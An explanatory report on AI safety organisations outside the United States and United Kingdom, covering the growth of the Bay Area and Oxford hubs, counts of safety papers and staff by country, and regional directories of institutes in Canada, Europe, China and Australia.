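# AI research institutes and safety organisations outside the United States and United Kingdom, and how location affects their agendas

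## How AI safety came to be concentrated in a few cities, and how location could matter

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes research on how models behave, tests for dangerous capabilities, proposals for regulation, and public campaigns. Most organisations that describe their work as AI safety are in a few American and British cities, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, London, Oxford and Cambridge. Groups elsewhere, from Montreal to Nairobi to Beijing, work on overlapping problems but are close to different governments and funders. It is hard to establish whether their location changes what they study, because people, money and ideas travel between cities, and because groups define "safety" differently.

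### What the terms cover

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very wide definition of the field, which includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They suspect that many researchers would agree if asked. In practice, they argue, people in the field often treat work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation as marginal and keep the word "safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems. One such risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. The definition matters because the borders of a field affect which researchers count as experts and whom governments invite to advise them. A group in Accra that studies election deepfakes is doing AI safety under the wide definition but may not be under the narrow one, so changing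 the definition can add much of a region's work to a count of AI safety research or remove it.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It omits bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader list of ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, security and existential risks. Both works concentrate on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable at the time.

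This report also distinguishes three kinds of organisation. A research institute, such as Mila in Montreal, does AI research in general, and safety may be a small part of it. A safety organisation's stated main purpose is to reduce AI risk, whether through research, policy work or campaigning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is a safety organisation in this sense, despite its name. An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that tests models and advises the state on their risks. Segun and colleagues trace the AISIs of the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The British AISI is now called the AI Security Institute.

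Advocacy is work meant to change public opinion or policy rather than produce research findings. An organisation can do both, or move from one to the other. MIRI says it shifted much of its effort from research to public communication in 2023. It now calls for a halt to AI development until researchers solve the alignment problem, which is how to make a system's goals match human values.

### How the hubs formed

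Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI dates its turn towards alignment to 2000–2003, though Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, finds it unclear when the institute stopped trying to build advanced AI itself. MIRI moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, explaining at the time that it would be in better contact with donors there and could find more collaborators. The investor Peter Thiel became a large donor in the same few years, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

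The British hub began at the University of Oxford, where the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. The money came from James Martin, whose school at the university gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), a member of FHI, recalls that much of the early work was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a primary topic around 2011. That January, FHI held its first conference on the subject, where Demis Hassabis spoke for DeepMind, a company newly founded in London. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Burden thinks its publicity may have contributed to the rise in research and funding that followed.

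The field was still tiny. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), FHI and MIRI did almost all of the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit programmes, and spending was perhaps $6.6 million. These figures cover only people who set out to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and exclude related work in mainstream computer science. That scope is reasonable for explaining how the hubs began, because these were the people who clustered there.

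Most new organisations grew out of existing ones or started near them. FHI's administrator became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. FHI's governance team left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the United States the decisive donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events up to June 2026, records the foundation's grants of $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and $55 million in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy was also the largest funder of FHI in its later years, with grants of £1.6 million and £13.3 million, so one foundation funded major organisations in three of the hubs.

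The companies that build frontier models also drew safety researchers to a few cities. AI Impacts notes that several key researchers had left non-profit and academic posts for DeepMind and OpenAI by the end of 2016. The wider industry was similarly concentrated. In an older count, CSET's *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity* found that 68 percent of the AI laboratories of four large American companies were abroad, but 68 percent of AI staff at the companies it studied were in the United States. The location of laboratories in countries such as Israel and India was therefore a poor guide to where most staff worked.

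Hiring then reinforced the pattern. An undated forum comment, *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, counted 112 AI safety and policy vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Of these, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 in London, and 35 elsewhere or remote. One board run from inside this community cannot represent AI safety worldwide, but it shows what a newcomer searching there would have found. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* points out that many of the jobs require or strongly favour moving to a hub, which is hardest for people in mid-career with settled lives.

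### Outside the two countries, but often in English

Organisations outside the United States and the United Kingdom can still work in English, which is an official or everyday working language in Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. These four countries have quite different connections to the hubs. Montreal is a centre of AI research in its own right. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, works there, and Mila shares the report's secretariat with the British AISI. Canada and Singapore both have AISIs. Safety organisations in Australia reviewed the 2026 report, but they are very far from any company that builds frontier models. Kenya, like the other three countries, nominated a member to the report's advisory panel, but Segun and colleagues found in 2025 that no African country had an AISI. Kenyan officials and academics use English, but many of the people who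 will use AI systems there speak Swahili or another language at home.

Research groups in distant English-speaking cities help to separate the effect of distance from that of language. A researcher in Sydney can read the same forums and apply to the same funders as one in Berkeley without a translator, so a language barrier would not explain a difference in their agendas. A group in Beijing is also far from Berkeley, but it works in a different language and under a different political system, and any of the three could explain a difference in agenda.

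Language also affects which organisations get noticed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. A researcher at the Berkeley centre soon objected that it had missed many Chinese groups, including some with "safety" in their names.

### Four channels from location to agenda

An agenda is the set of questions an organisation chooses to work on and the weight it gives each. Location could change it through money, access to officials, access to colleagues and models, and local risks and languages.

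Location affects research agendas most directly through money. Donors tend to fund people they meet, which is why MIRI wanted to be near them, and governments mostly fund institutions in their own country. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* says government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and lists $159 million for the British AISI, $36.5 million in Canada and $19.7 million in Australia. Government funding probably ties an agenda to a place more closely than a foundation grant does, because a government has to justify the spending to its own taxpayers.

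FHI's early years show how funding can change an institute's research. The European Union funded its first major project, on human enhancement. Sandberg writes that the institute sometimes did less relevant research "just to pay the bills", and that a later project on risk models for the reinsurer Amlin was useful but not a natural fit.

Officials matter because they are an audience for a group's work, and nearby officials ask for particular things. Eight FHI researchers received invitations to present to the British Parliament, and several junior ones went on secondment into government. FHI also reached the United Nations and the European Parliament, but a group in another country would struggle to arrange secondments to the British government like those Sandberg describes. Where the local state does little on AI safety, a group may have nobody to advise. Segun and colleagues report concrete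 activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 percent of the African states with available measurements. A group in one of the other states might reasonably spend its time persuading a ministry to take up the subject at all.

Access to colleagues and access to models are concentrated in the same places because the same companies employ many of the researchers and control many of the models. When the British AISI had a team of 30 in London, it planned a second office in San Francisco to recruit in the Bay Area and engage with the largest laboratories, according to CoStar's *British Government's AI Safety Branch Plans First US Hub in San Francisco*. If a state body in one hub wanted an office in another, a small group in neither is probably at a disadvantage, though how much depends on the access it needs. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose developer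 has published its parameters, and anyone with a budget can query a commercial one. Early access to an unreleased model, or access to the internals of a closed one, requires the developer's consent. If location affects research agendas through model access, organisations outside the hubs can be expected to do relatively more of their testing on open or already released models.

Local risks and languages could change an organisation's agenda even if money and access were equal everywhere. Segun and colleagues discuss police use of facial recognition in Uganda, AI-generated hate speech during the war in Tigray, and African states' reliance on American and Chinese cloud companies. They propose an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. A developer in California has less reason to build such tests and fewer staff who could check the results.

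### Three rival explanations

Even if organisations in Nairobi and Berkeley turn out to have different agendas, their locations might not be the cause.

Founders may choose both the place and the agenda. If MIRI's own chronology is right, it took up alignment before it moved to California, so it cannot have got the idea there. Burden's doubt about the dates weakens this argument a little. Bostrom published on existential risk in 2002, three years before he founded FHI. MIRI also stayed in Berkeley when its leaders, who had lost confidence in technical progress, turned it from research towards public campaigning in 2023. A founder's control has limits, however. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. This was the effect of the host institution more than of the city, since other organisations nearby carried on.

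Funders may choose a group's agenda, with location affecting only which funders the group meets. FHI stayed in Oxford throughout, and its range of work widened once Open Philanthropy gave it large unrestricted grants. However, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* shows a large mismatch between funding and research attention. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, drew about 37 times the attention that its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict. This is weaker evidence against funders' influence than it seems, because companies such as Anthropic pay for interpretability research from their own budgets, which do not appear as grants.

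Alternatively, researchers everywhere may follow the same science. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological study, identifies four ways in which the field's ideas develop and spread: online communities, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Researchers can take part in all four without an office in a hub. Segun and colleagues call for an African agenda, but they adopt the three risk categories of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

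The risks they list under those headings are different. Their section on malicious use includes surveillance of opposition movements and the influence of foreign technology companies. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues use the same category for criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Comparing only the headings would suggest that location makes no difference.

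The table sets out observations that would favour each explanation, and others that would count against it.

| Explanation | Would favour it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Location itself | An organisation changes its questions after a move, under the same leaders and main funder | Organisations that move keep their agendas; neighbours resemble each other no more than distant groups do |
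| Founders choose place and agenda | The founders' earlier writings already contain the agenda | The agenda drifts towards local concerns while the founders stay in charge |
| Funders choose the agenda | The questions change soon after a new main funder arrives, without a move | The agenda survives a change of main funder |
| Researchers follow the same science | Topics rise and fall in all countries at about the same time | Organisations of the same type, in the same discipline, keep different priorities for years |

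These tests depend mostly on dates. Two groups with the same funder may look alike because the funder shaped them or because it chose groups that already agreed with it, and only the order of events can distinguish these explanations. Some cases will remain mixed, such as MIRI, which moved partly to be near donors, so the effects of money and location on it are hard to separate even in principle.

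The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope in 2026, which allows a cleaner test of whether shared science or local conditions shape agendas. African organisations took their categories from the 2025 edition, which still covered bias, privacy and environmental harm. If they now drop these subjects too, the shared science is shaping their agendas. If they keep the categories and continue to work on these subjects, local conditions are the more likely cause, provided that their funders have not changed.

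## Counts of papers and staff by country

AI safety research appears less concentrated in the United States and the United Kingdom when measured by papers than by staff. Among the ten countries with the most safety papers, more than half of the credits go to countries other than these two. At organisations dedicated to technical safety, perhaps a tenth of the staff work outside them. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the two counts include.

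### Papers in the Observatory's count

The best-documented count of papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to CSET at Georgetown, which draws on records of more than 280 million scholarly articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. Authors at American organisations contributed to 30 percent of these articles, those at Chinese organisations to 12 percent, and those at European organisations to 18 percent. Among the most-cited 10 percent of each year's articles, the American share was 44 percent, the Chinese share 18 percent and the European share 17 percent.

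These counts use a deliberately broad definition of safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines it as work on making AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, once they are in real use. This covers robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, explainability, unwanted bias and alignment with human values, but not theoretical ethics or most research on privacy and public policy.

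ETO uses a model to apply this definition because there are too many abstracts to read by hand. ETO staff first labelled 2,806 articles by hand as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers, working from the same written definition, independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the ETO labels 75 percent of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly keyword searches, used them to label a larger set of articles automatically, and trained the model on the result. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, 73.1 percent of the articles the model picked were safety research in the annotators' view (its precision), and it found 79.8 percent of the articles that were (its recall).

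Accuracy is probably lower across the whole corpus than on the hand-labelled set, which included extra papers from conferences close to the subject. Where relevant papers are rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the papers a model selects. These errors affect a comparison of countries only if error rates differ between countries, and ETO does not report testing for this.

ETO, which publishes the figures on its Research Almanac website, counts an article once for each country where an author's organisation is based, according to the site's *Documentation*. A paper by one author in Texas and another in Tokyo therefore counts for both the United States and Japan. The count uses authors' workplaces rather than their nationalities, which suits a question about location. Articles with no recorded affiliation are included in the world total but not in any country's count, so the national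 shares are somewhat too low.

ETO has published three editions of the count. *The state of global AI safety research* covered 2017–2022, and *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* brought the data forward to 2019–2024 this year.

| Years covered | Safety articles | US, China, Europe: all articles | US, China, Europe: most cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40%, 12%, 19% | 58%, 20%, 15% |
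| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30%, 12%, 18% | 44%, 18%, 17% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied by the country figures) | 21%, 12%, no European total | 30%, 16%, no European total |

The American share appears to have halved in two updates, but part of that fall comes from changes in the data. In the earlier edition, 30 percent of 45,000 articles were American, or about 13,500. The newest edition, on the ETO Almanac's *AI safety* page, has only 11,829, even though it drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. The count could not have fallen this way unless the records had been revised. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO rebuilt its data on authors' affiliations, which lowered some countries' counts, and dropped a commercial source that had supplied about 7 percent of the publications.

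Growth rates within the newest edition are a better guide because they all come from the same records. Every other country in the top ten grew faster than the United States, ranging from 109 percent in France to 1,481 percent in India, which started from very little. China grew by 365 percent. The American share has therefore fallen relative to the other leading countries, but the size of the fall cannot be determined from the three editions.

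The same page gives Germany 5 percent of articles, the United Kingdom and India 4 percent each, Canada 3 percent and Australia 2 percent. Among the most cited articles, Australia's share is 4 percent and Singapore joins the list with 3 percent. The ten leading countries have 31,796 article credits in total, 55 percent of which go to the eight countries other than the United States and the United Kingdom. In the equivalent list for highly cited work, the other eight have 52 percent. A paper written jointly in Beijing and Boston is credited to both China and the United States, so it counts in both groups.

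### Papers published only in Chinese

This count misses some Chinese work because the corpus lacks many Chinese journals and the Almanac excludes any article that has neither an English title nor an English abstract. An older CSET brief, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, could draw on China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database, but ETO says that it and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to such sources.

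Nobody outside China seems to know how many papers this removes. If Chinese organisations had published *x* further safety articles only in Chinese, their share for 2019–2024 would be (6,772 + *x*) divided by (56,000 + *x*). About 5,060 extra articles would bring them level with the United States, at 19 percent each. That would mean about three articles published only in Chinese for every four of theirs that the Almanac already counts, which is a lot but not absurd for a country with its own large system of journals.

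The citation figures have the same weakness, because ETO counts only citations between articles in its corpus. A citation from a Chinese journal missing from the corpus adds nothing to the cited author's total.

ETO reports that Chinese authors are less prevalent in safety research than in AI research as a whole. The language problem affects this finding less than the others because ETO applied the English-language rule to both groups. Leaving out Chinese-language papers could produce the result only if Chinese researchers publish safety work in Chinese more often than they do other AI work. They may do so when writing for domestic readers, for example in studies of how models behave in Chinese or papers for Chinese standards bodies. Local conditions would probably show most clearly in papers of this kind, so the count is weakest for the papers that would be most useful for judging the effect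 of location.

### Staff at safety organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that organisations working on AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and governance, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. Two half-time workers count as one FTE.

The author found organisations through web searches and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Where only part of an organisation worked on safety, the author guessed the fraction. The author also thanks Ryan Kidd of MATS, a Berkeley training programme for safety researchers, for data on organisations. A list that draws on a Californian programme's data will probably favour the hubs.

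The Berkeley researcher who noticed the missing Chinese groups also argued that the analysis counted staff at self-described safety organisations and overlooked academics who do the same work under another name. The author agreed. The researcher added that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs where the dataset gave 10, so the undercounting was not confined to distant countries. Another reader asked why Good Ancestors in Australia, Pour Demain in Switzerland and the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels were absent. The author replied that the search had missed them and promised to work on including them. The printed table of non-technical organisations lists none of the three. It has 45 rows and 489 FTEs, but the summary above it now gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, so the author may have added some groups without updating the table.

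A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed full-time-equivalent staff did work relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. The dataset therefore probably overstates the staff of some groups inside the hubs, and it also misses groups outside them.

### A recount by main seat

The dataset has no column for location, so finding the share outside the United States and the United Kingdom requires a rule and some judgement. This section counts a university group under its university's country and any other organisation under the country of its head office. An organisation with several offices is counted entirely at its main one, so all 30 of Google DeepMind's FTEs are counted in London and all three of Lakera's in Zurich. Groups that work remotely or across borders and have no obvious main office go in a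 separate row.

The technical table lists a total of 645 FTEs, but its rows add up to 629. Removing three bodies that closed in 2024, which had 25 FTEs between them, leaves 66 groups and 604 FTEs. No public register confirms where all of these groups are based, and a few of the smaller ones could be assigned to the wrong country.

| Main seat | Groups | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The 42 active groups not named below, including Anthropic, METR and Goodfire | 370 | 61.3% |
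| United Kingdom | AISI, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, David Krueger's group, Conjecture, the London Initiative for AI Safety, Geodesic, Aligned AI, Formation Research, ARIA | 143 | 23.7% |
| Other countries | LawZero (Canada), Yaodong Yang's group (China), GoodAI and ACS (Czech Republic), Lakera (Switzerland) | 33 | 5.5% |
| No clear single seat | Apart Research, Timaeus, PIBBSS, Cadenza Labs, Meaning Alignment Institute, Aether, CaML, CORAL, Orthogonal | 58 | 9.6% |

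*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Yoshua Bengio among its contributors under LawZero, Mila and the Université de Montréal, which is consistent with counting LawZero under Canada.

Organisations outside the United States and United Kingdom employ 5.5 percent of the technical staff if none of the groups without a clear base is counted among them, and 15.1 percent if all are. Apart Research accounts for 30 of the 58 FTEs in those groups. The dataset lists Krueger's group, with 15 FTEs, under Cambridge. Counting this one professor's group under Montreal instead, where Krueger has also worked, would raise the lower figure from 5.5 to 7.9 percent.

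Adding the missing groups is harder, because few of them have documented staff numbers. Three outside organisations missing from the technical table appear in the non-technical one with staff figures: SaferAI in France with 14 FTEs, Concordia AI in Beijing with 8, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance with 5. Including all 27 FTEs raises the outside share to 60 of 631, or 9.5 percent, and to 18.7 percent with the groups that have no clear base. This estimate is generous, since the author classed all three organisations as non-technical. If half of their staff do technical work, the 9.5 percent falls to 7.5 percent. Also correcting the Berkeley centre's undercount would lower it very slightly further.

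Larger omissions could change the result more. The technical table has no row for Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institution that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists as doing technical research and evaluations comparable to an AISI's. The outside share would reach a quarter if the search had missed about 157 FTEs outside the two countries, roughly three times the 50 that the dataset gives the British AISI for technical work. Small charities in Europe and Australia could not account for that many, but a few large Chinese laboratories could under a generous definition of safety.

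Policy work is less concentrated than technical work. Without the nine rows for advocacy groups, the non-technical table has 410 FTEs, and bodies with a clear seat in Brussels, Geneva, Beijing or France account for 109 of them, or 27 percent. The European AI Office, the European Union's own AI body, accounts for 50 of the 109, and without it the share drops to 16 percent. The difference from the technical table still makes sense, because a government that regulates AI has to employ people to do it, usually in its own capital, while a donor can fund technical research anywhere.

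Even that lower figure includes a doubtful entry, the 10 FTEs that the dataset lists for the China AI Safety and Development Association. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes the association as a network of existing institutions with no staff and almost no budget. If so, people on other institutions' payrolls do its work, and a table of employers will either list staff it doesn't have or leave it out.

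MATS may publish a fuller count. The notes' author spent several weeks in spring 2026 trying to find every organisation in the field for MATS, with its headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information, and expected MATS to publish a formal report later that year. MATS does not appear to have done so by early October.

The notes also describe problems that will affect the report. Some people hold posts at several organisations and may be counted more than once, while contractors like the author are not counted at all. One incubator for young researchers devotes only an estimated 10 to 25 percent of its effort to AI, and the author was unsure how to count its staff. The survey could still improve on the 2025 figures by recording where each organisation is based and searching in Chinese, though the notes do not mention either.

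### How the definition changes the map

The paper count places more than half of the leading countries' work outside the United States and the United Kingdom, while the staff count places 5 to 15 percent of the technical work there. The two counts use different units and definitions. ETO includes any academic who writes a qualifying paper, even one who spends the rest of the year on other work. The staff count includes organisations that focus on, or contribute significantly to, the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities. CSET has released its safety classifier's results for articles in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. A researcher could use these data to separate the effects of unit and definition by keeping only the papers on alignment or loss of control and recomputing the national shares.

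The lists of organisations give some idea of what the broad definition adds. Tsinghua University has 588 safety articles in ETO's newest edition, second only to Carnegie Mellon University, and ranks first for highly cited work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is third by number of articles and the Technical University of Munich ninth. None of the three appears in the staff dataset. Among companies, the German engineering firm Robert Bosch has 93 articles, more than Nvidia. Bosch is also one of the most prolific corporate publishers on autonomy, a field that includes self-driving vehicles, so much of its safety work may concern whether vehicles behave reliably on the road. Engineers would call this safety work, but few AI safety researchers in Berkeley would consider Bosch part of their field.

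The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) credits China with 19 percent of articles on autonomy from 2019–2024 and the United States with 18 percent. A definition of safety that included most of this research would reduce the American lead in safety papers, while one limited to loss of control would probably increase it.

The Georgetown researchers used the broader of the disputed meanings of "AI safety", as Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported. An earlier CSET brief covered only robustness, interpretability and reward learning (how to give a system the goals its designers intend), though CSET said that AI safety included more than these. That brief covered fewer topics than the Almanac but more languages, because the corpus still included the Chinese database at the time.

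Although broad, the Almanac's definition mostly leaves out public policy and excludes research on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise governments. Much of what Segun and colleagues propose for Africa, such as new institutions and protection against foreign dependence, would fall outside it. No African or Latin American country is in either of ETO's top tens. For Africa, that reflects a shortage of technical papers in English and is very little indication of how many people there work on the risks of AI.

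## Directories of institutes and safety organisations, region by region

Directories list many groups that counts of papers and staff leave out. In Canada, continental Europe and China, much of the technical safety work happens in large institutes that study AI in general, and the dedicated safety organisations are small. In the rest of Asia and in Africa, dedicated groups more often train people or work on policy. The most prominent newcomers are government bodies, including the AI safety institutes that Australia and Germany opened in mid-2026.

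### How the directories choose their entries

The AI safety community's best-known map dates from 2023. *Map of AI Safety v2*, the post announcing its current version, lists 16 categories, including empirical research, governance, funding, blogs and podcasts, and adds a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. Readers can suggest additions and corrections in the comments or through a form. The map groups entries by type of work rather than by country, which suits newcomers looking for a course or a job but makes it hard to see how much work happens in, for example, South America. Coverage also depends on who sends suggestions, and people already in the English-speaking community are the most likely to do so.

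Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* lists 117 organisations in 16 countries. It is more useful for finding organisations than for counting them, because its standard for inclusion varies and it marks all of them as active, so readers cannot tell which have closed. According to its note on one French company founded in 2023, the company was included only because a user asked, and no strong primary source confirmed a safety mission.

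The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* names many groups in its credits that neither directory was designed to find. Bengio and colleagues list the employer of nearly every writer, along with 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies that reviewed drafts. An organisation's presence shows only that somebody there contributed, but the credits provide an independent list to compare with the map.

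The table covers the main research institutes and safety organisations outside the United States and the United Kingdom. It leaves out campaign groups and government AISIs; the AISIs have their own table below.

| Organisation | Seat | Type | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mila | Montreal | Research institute | AI in general; shares the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Vector Institute | Toronto | Research institute | AI in general |
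| Krueger AI Safety Lab | Montreal, at Mila (moved from Cambridge) | Safety organisation | Technical: experiments on AI safety |
| LawZero | Montreal | Safety organisation | Technical: AI systems that are safe by design |
| AI Governance & Safety Canada | Canada | Safety organisation | Policy: white papers and proposals for legislation |
| Trajectory Labs | Toronto | Safety organisation | Training and community: workspace and events |
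| Inria | France | Research institute | Computer science in general |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Tübingen, Germany | Research institute | AI in general |
| SaferAI | France | Safety organisation | Policy: risk models, company ratings and standards |
| Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) | France | Safety organisation | Policy: research and public education on extreme risks |
| KIRA Center | Berlin | Safety organisation | Policy: risks from advanced AI |
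| Simon Institute | Geneva | Safety organisation | Policy: international governance |
| Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) | Prague, at Charles University | Safety organisation | Technical: systems of many humans and AI agents |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Shanghai | Research institute, government-backed | AI in general; safety benchmarks |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Beijing | Research institute, government-backed | Large models; model testing; international dialogue |
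| Concordia AI | Beijing | Safety organisation, social enterprise | Policy: safety in China and links abroad |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Beijing | Safety organisation | Policy: frameworks for safety and governance |
| AI Safety Asia | Several Asian countries | Safety organisation | Training: courses for civil servants; regional policy research |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | Singapore | Safety organisation | Training and community: workspace, talks and hackathons |
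| WhiteBox Research | Philippines | Safety organisation | Training: interpretability researchers for South-East Asia |
| Gradient Institute | Australia | Safety organisation | Technical: safe and responsible AI |
| Good Ancestors | Australia | Safety organisation | Policy: lobbying on AI safety |
| Global Center on AI Governance | South Africa | Research institute | AI policy, especially in Africa |
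| ILINA Program | Kenya | Safety organisation | Training: African researchers, with some policy work |
| Frontier AI Safety Research (FAIR) | Argentina | Safety organisation | Technical: theory and experiments |
| ALTER | Israel | Safety organisation | Technical and policy: theory, governance and advocacy |

### Canada and continental Europe

Canadian groups cluster in Montreal and Toronto, near the country's two best-known AI institutes. The Krueger AI Safety Lab has moved from the University of Cambridge to Mila, so its staff in the 2025 dataset now belong under Canada. Mila does not appear in that dataset because most of its researchers work on subjects other than safety. An institute like Mila can give a safety group students, colleagues and administrative support without anyone having to found a charity, which may be one reason Canada has few independent technical groups.

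Six of the ten people in leading posts on the *International AI Safety Report* (the chair, lead writers, chapter leads and core writers) gave affiliations in Canada, France or Germany. Two were at Mila, and one each at Inria, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, SaferAI and the KIRA Center. Three others were at Oxford, Harvard or Stanford, and one was independent. In the wider writing group, only three of the 24 members were at institutions clearly outside the United States and the United Kingdom, namely the University of Toronto, Maastricht University and Concordia AI.

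Yoshua Bengio's position probably explains part of this contrast. He chairs the report, Mila supplies five of the 14 members of its secretariat, and his two advisers during the planning phase came from the KIRA Center and Mila. The writing group needed specialists in many subjects, and most of those it found worked in the United States or Britain. The leading posts are therefore good evidence that capable people work at these institutes, but much weaker evidence of how many.

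In continental Europe, policy groups tend to be based near the officials they want to reach. The Simon Institute teaches diplomats and civil servants about frontier AI from Geneva, where the United Nations has its main European office. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank whose work extends beyond AI, advises governments from Brussels. The Talos Fellowship, a training programme, brings graduates to Brussels for a policy summit and helps some of them into paid placements. SaferAI works on technical standards, which matter in Europe because companies can use them to show that they comply with the law.

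Technical groups in Europe have less reason to be near a government. ACS is part of Charles University in Prague and studies what happens when many people and advanced AI systems interact. Prague also hosts an annual four-day summer school on methods in alignment research. A group in Berkeley could do the same research and teaching. Location seems to have had more effect on who joined ACS and which university hosts it than on what it studies.

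### China

Chinese safety research takes place largely in bodies with close ties to the state. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* searched open sources in late 2024 for government-linked institutions doing similar work to the American and British AISIs, and recommended five for foreign institutes to approach. Two are the research institutes in the table. The other three are a policy institute at Tsinghua University, a committee of the national standards body, and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank. Both research institutes had done some work in technical research, standards and international cooperation, the three areas the review examined.

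Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus, but it runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, which includes some safety tests written elsewhere. Its researchers have also written their own safety tests, including SALAD-Bench and FLAMES. SALAD-Bench covers toxic content, help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and attempts to manipulate people. FLAMES tests whether models' answers in Chinese reflect human values. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, has spoken publicly about severe risks, including loss of control.

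The lab's stated purpose is thus national, but many of the dangers it tests for also concern researchers in London or San Francisco. The weapons tests could have come from any country with a large AI laboratory. FLAMES most clearly reflects the lab's location of the work listed here, because a test written in Chinese meets a need that English tests do not.

BAAI develops AI models and runs its own testing platform, FlagEval. Its annual conference has included a forum on AI safety with speakers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. It has also been closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings mainly between Chinese and Western scientists. At the meeting BAAI co-hosted in Beijing, participants discussed catastrophic and even existential risks from misuse and loss of control.

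Some capable Chinese institutes are not open to foreign partners. Researchers at Peng Cheng Lab have worked on safety, and its director has warned of severe accidents, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considers the lab less suitable for cooperation because of its close military links. A directory compiled from international projects would therefore tend to omit such a lab, however much safety research it did.

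Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is the best-known dedicated safety organisation in China. It publishes an English newsletter about Chinese work on AI safety, and in March 2024 it joined CAICT, a Chinese ministry's think tank, in asking companies for examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. A group in Washington could translate Chinese documents, but would have difficulty issuing a joint call with CAICT.

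### The rest of Asia, and the Pacific

Australia has the widest range of groups in this region, from lobbyists to a government institute. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, ministers Ayres and Charlton presented the institute as a way to evaluate AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. It opened on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*, and the government linked it to the public trust that a domestic AI industry would need.

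Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its stated goals are to test new models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to harms, and shape AI development and governance "in Australia's interests". Its technical partners include the national science agency CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. It has also signed memorandums of understanding with developers of frontier models. Its research covers how advanced systems behave in complex settings with many agents, how risks change as people and AI systems interact, and how to measure emerging risks better.

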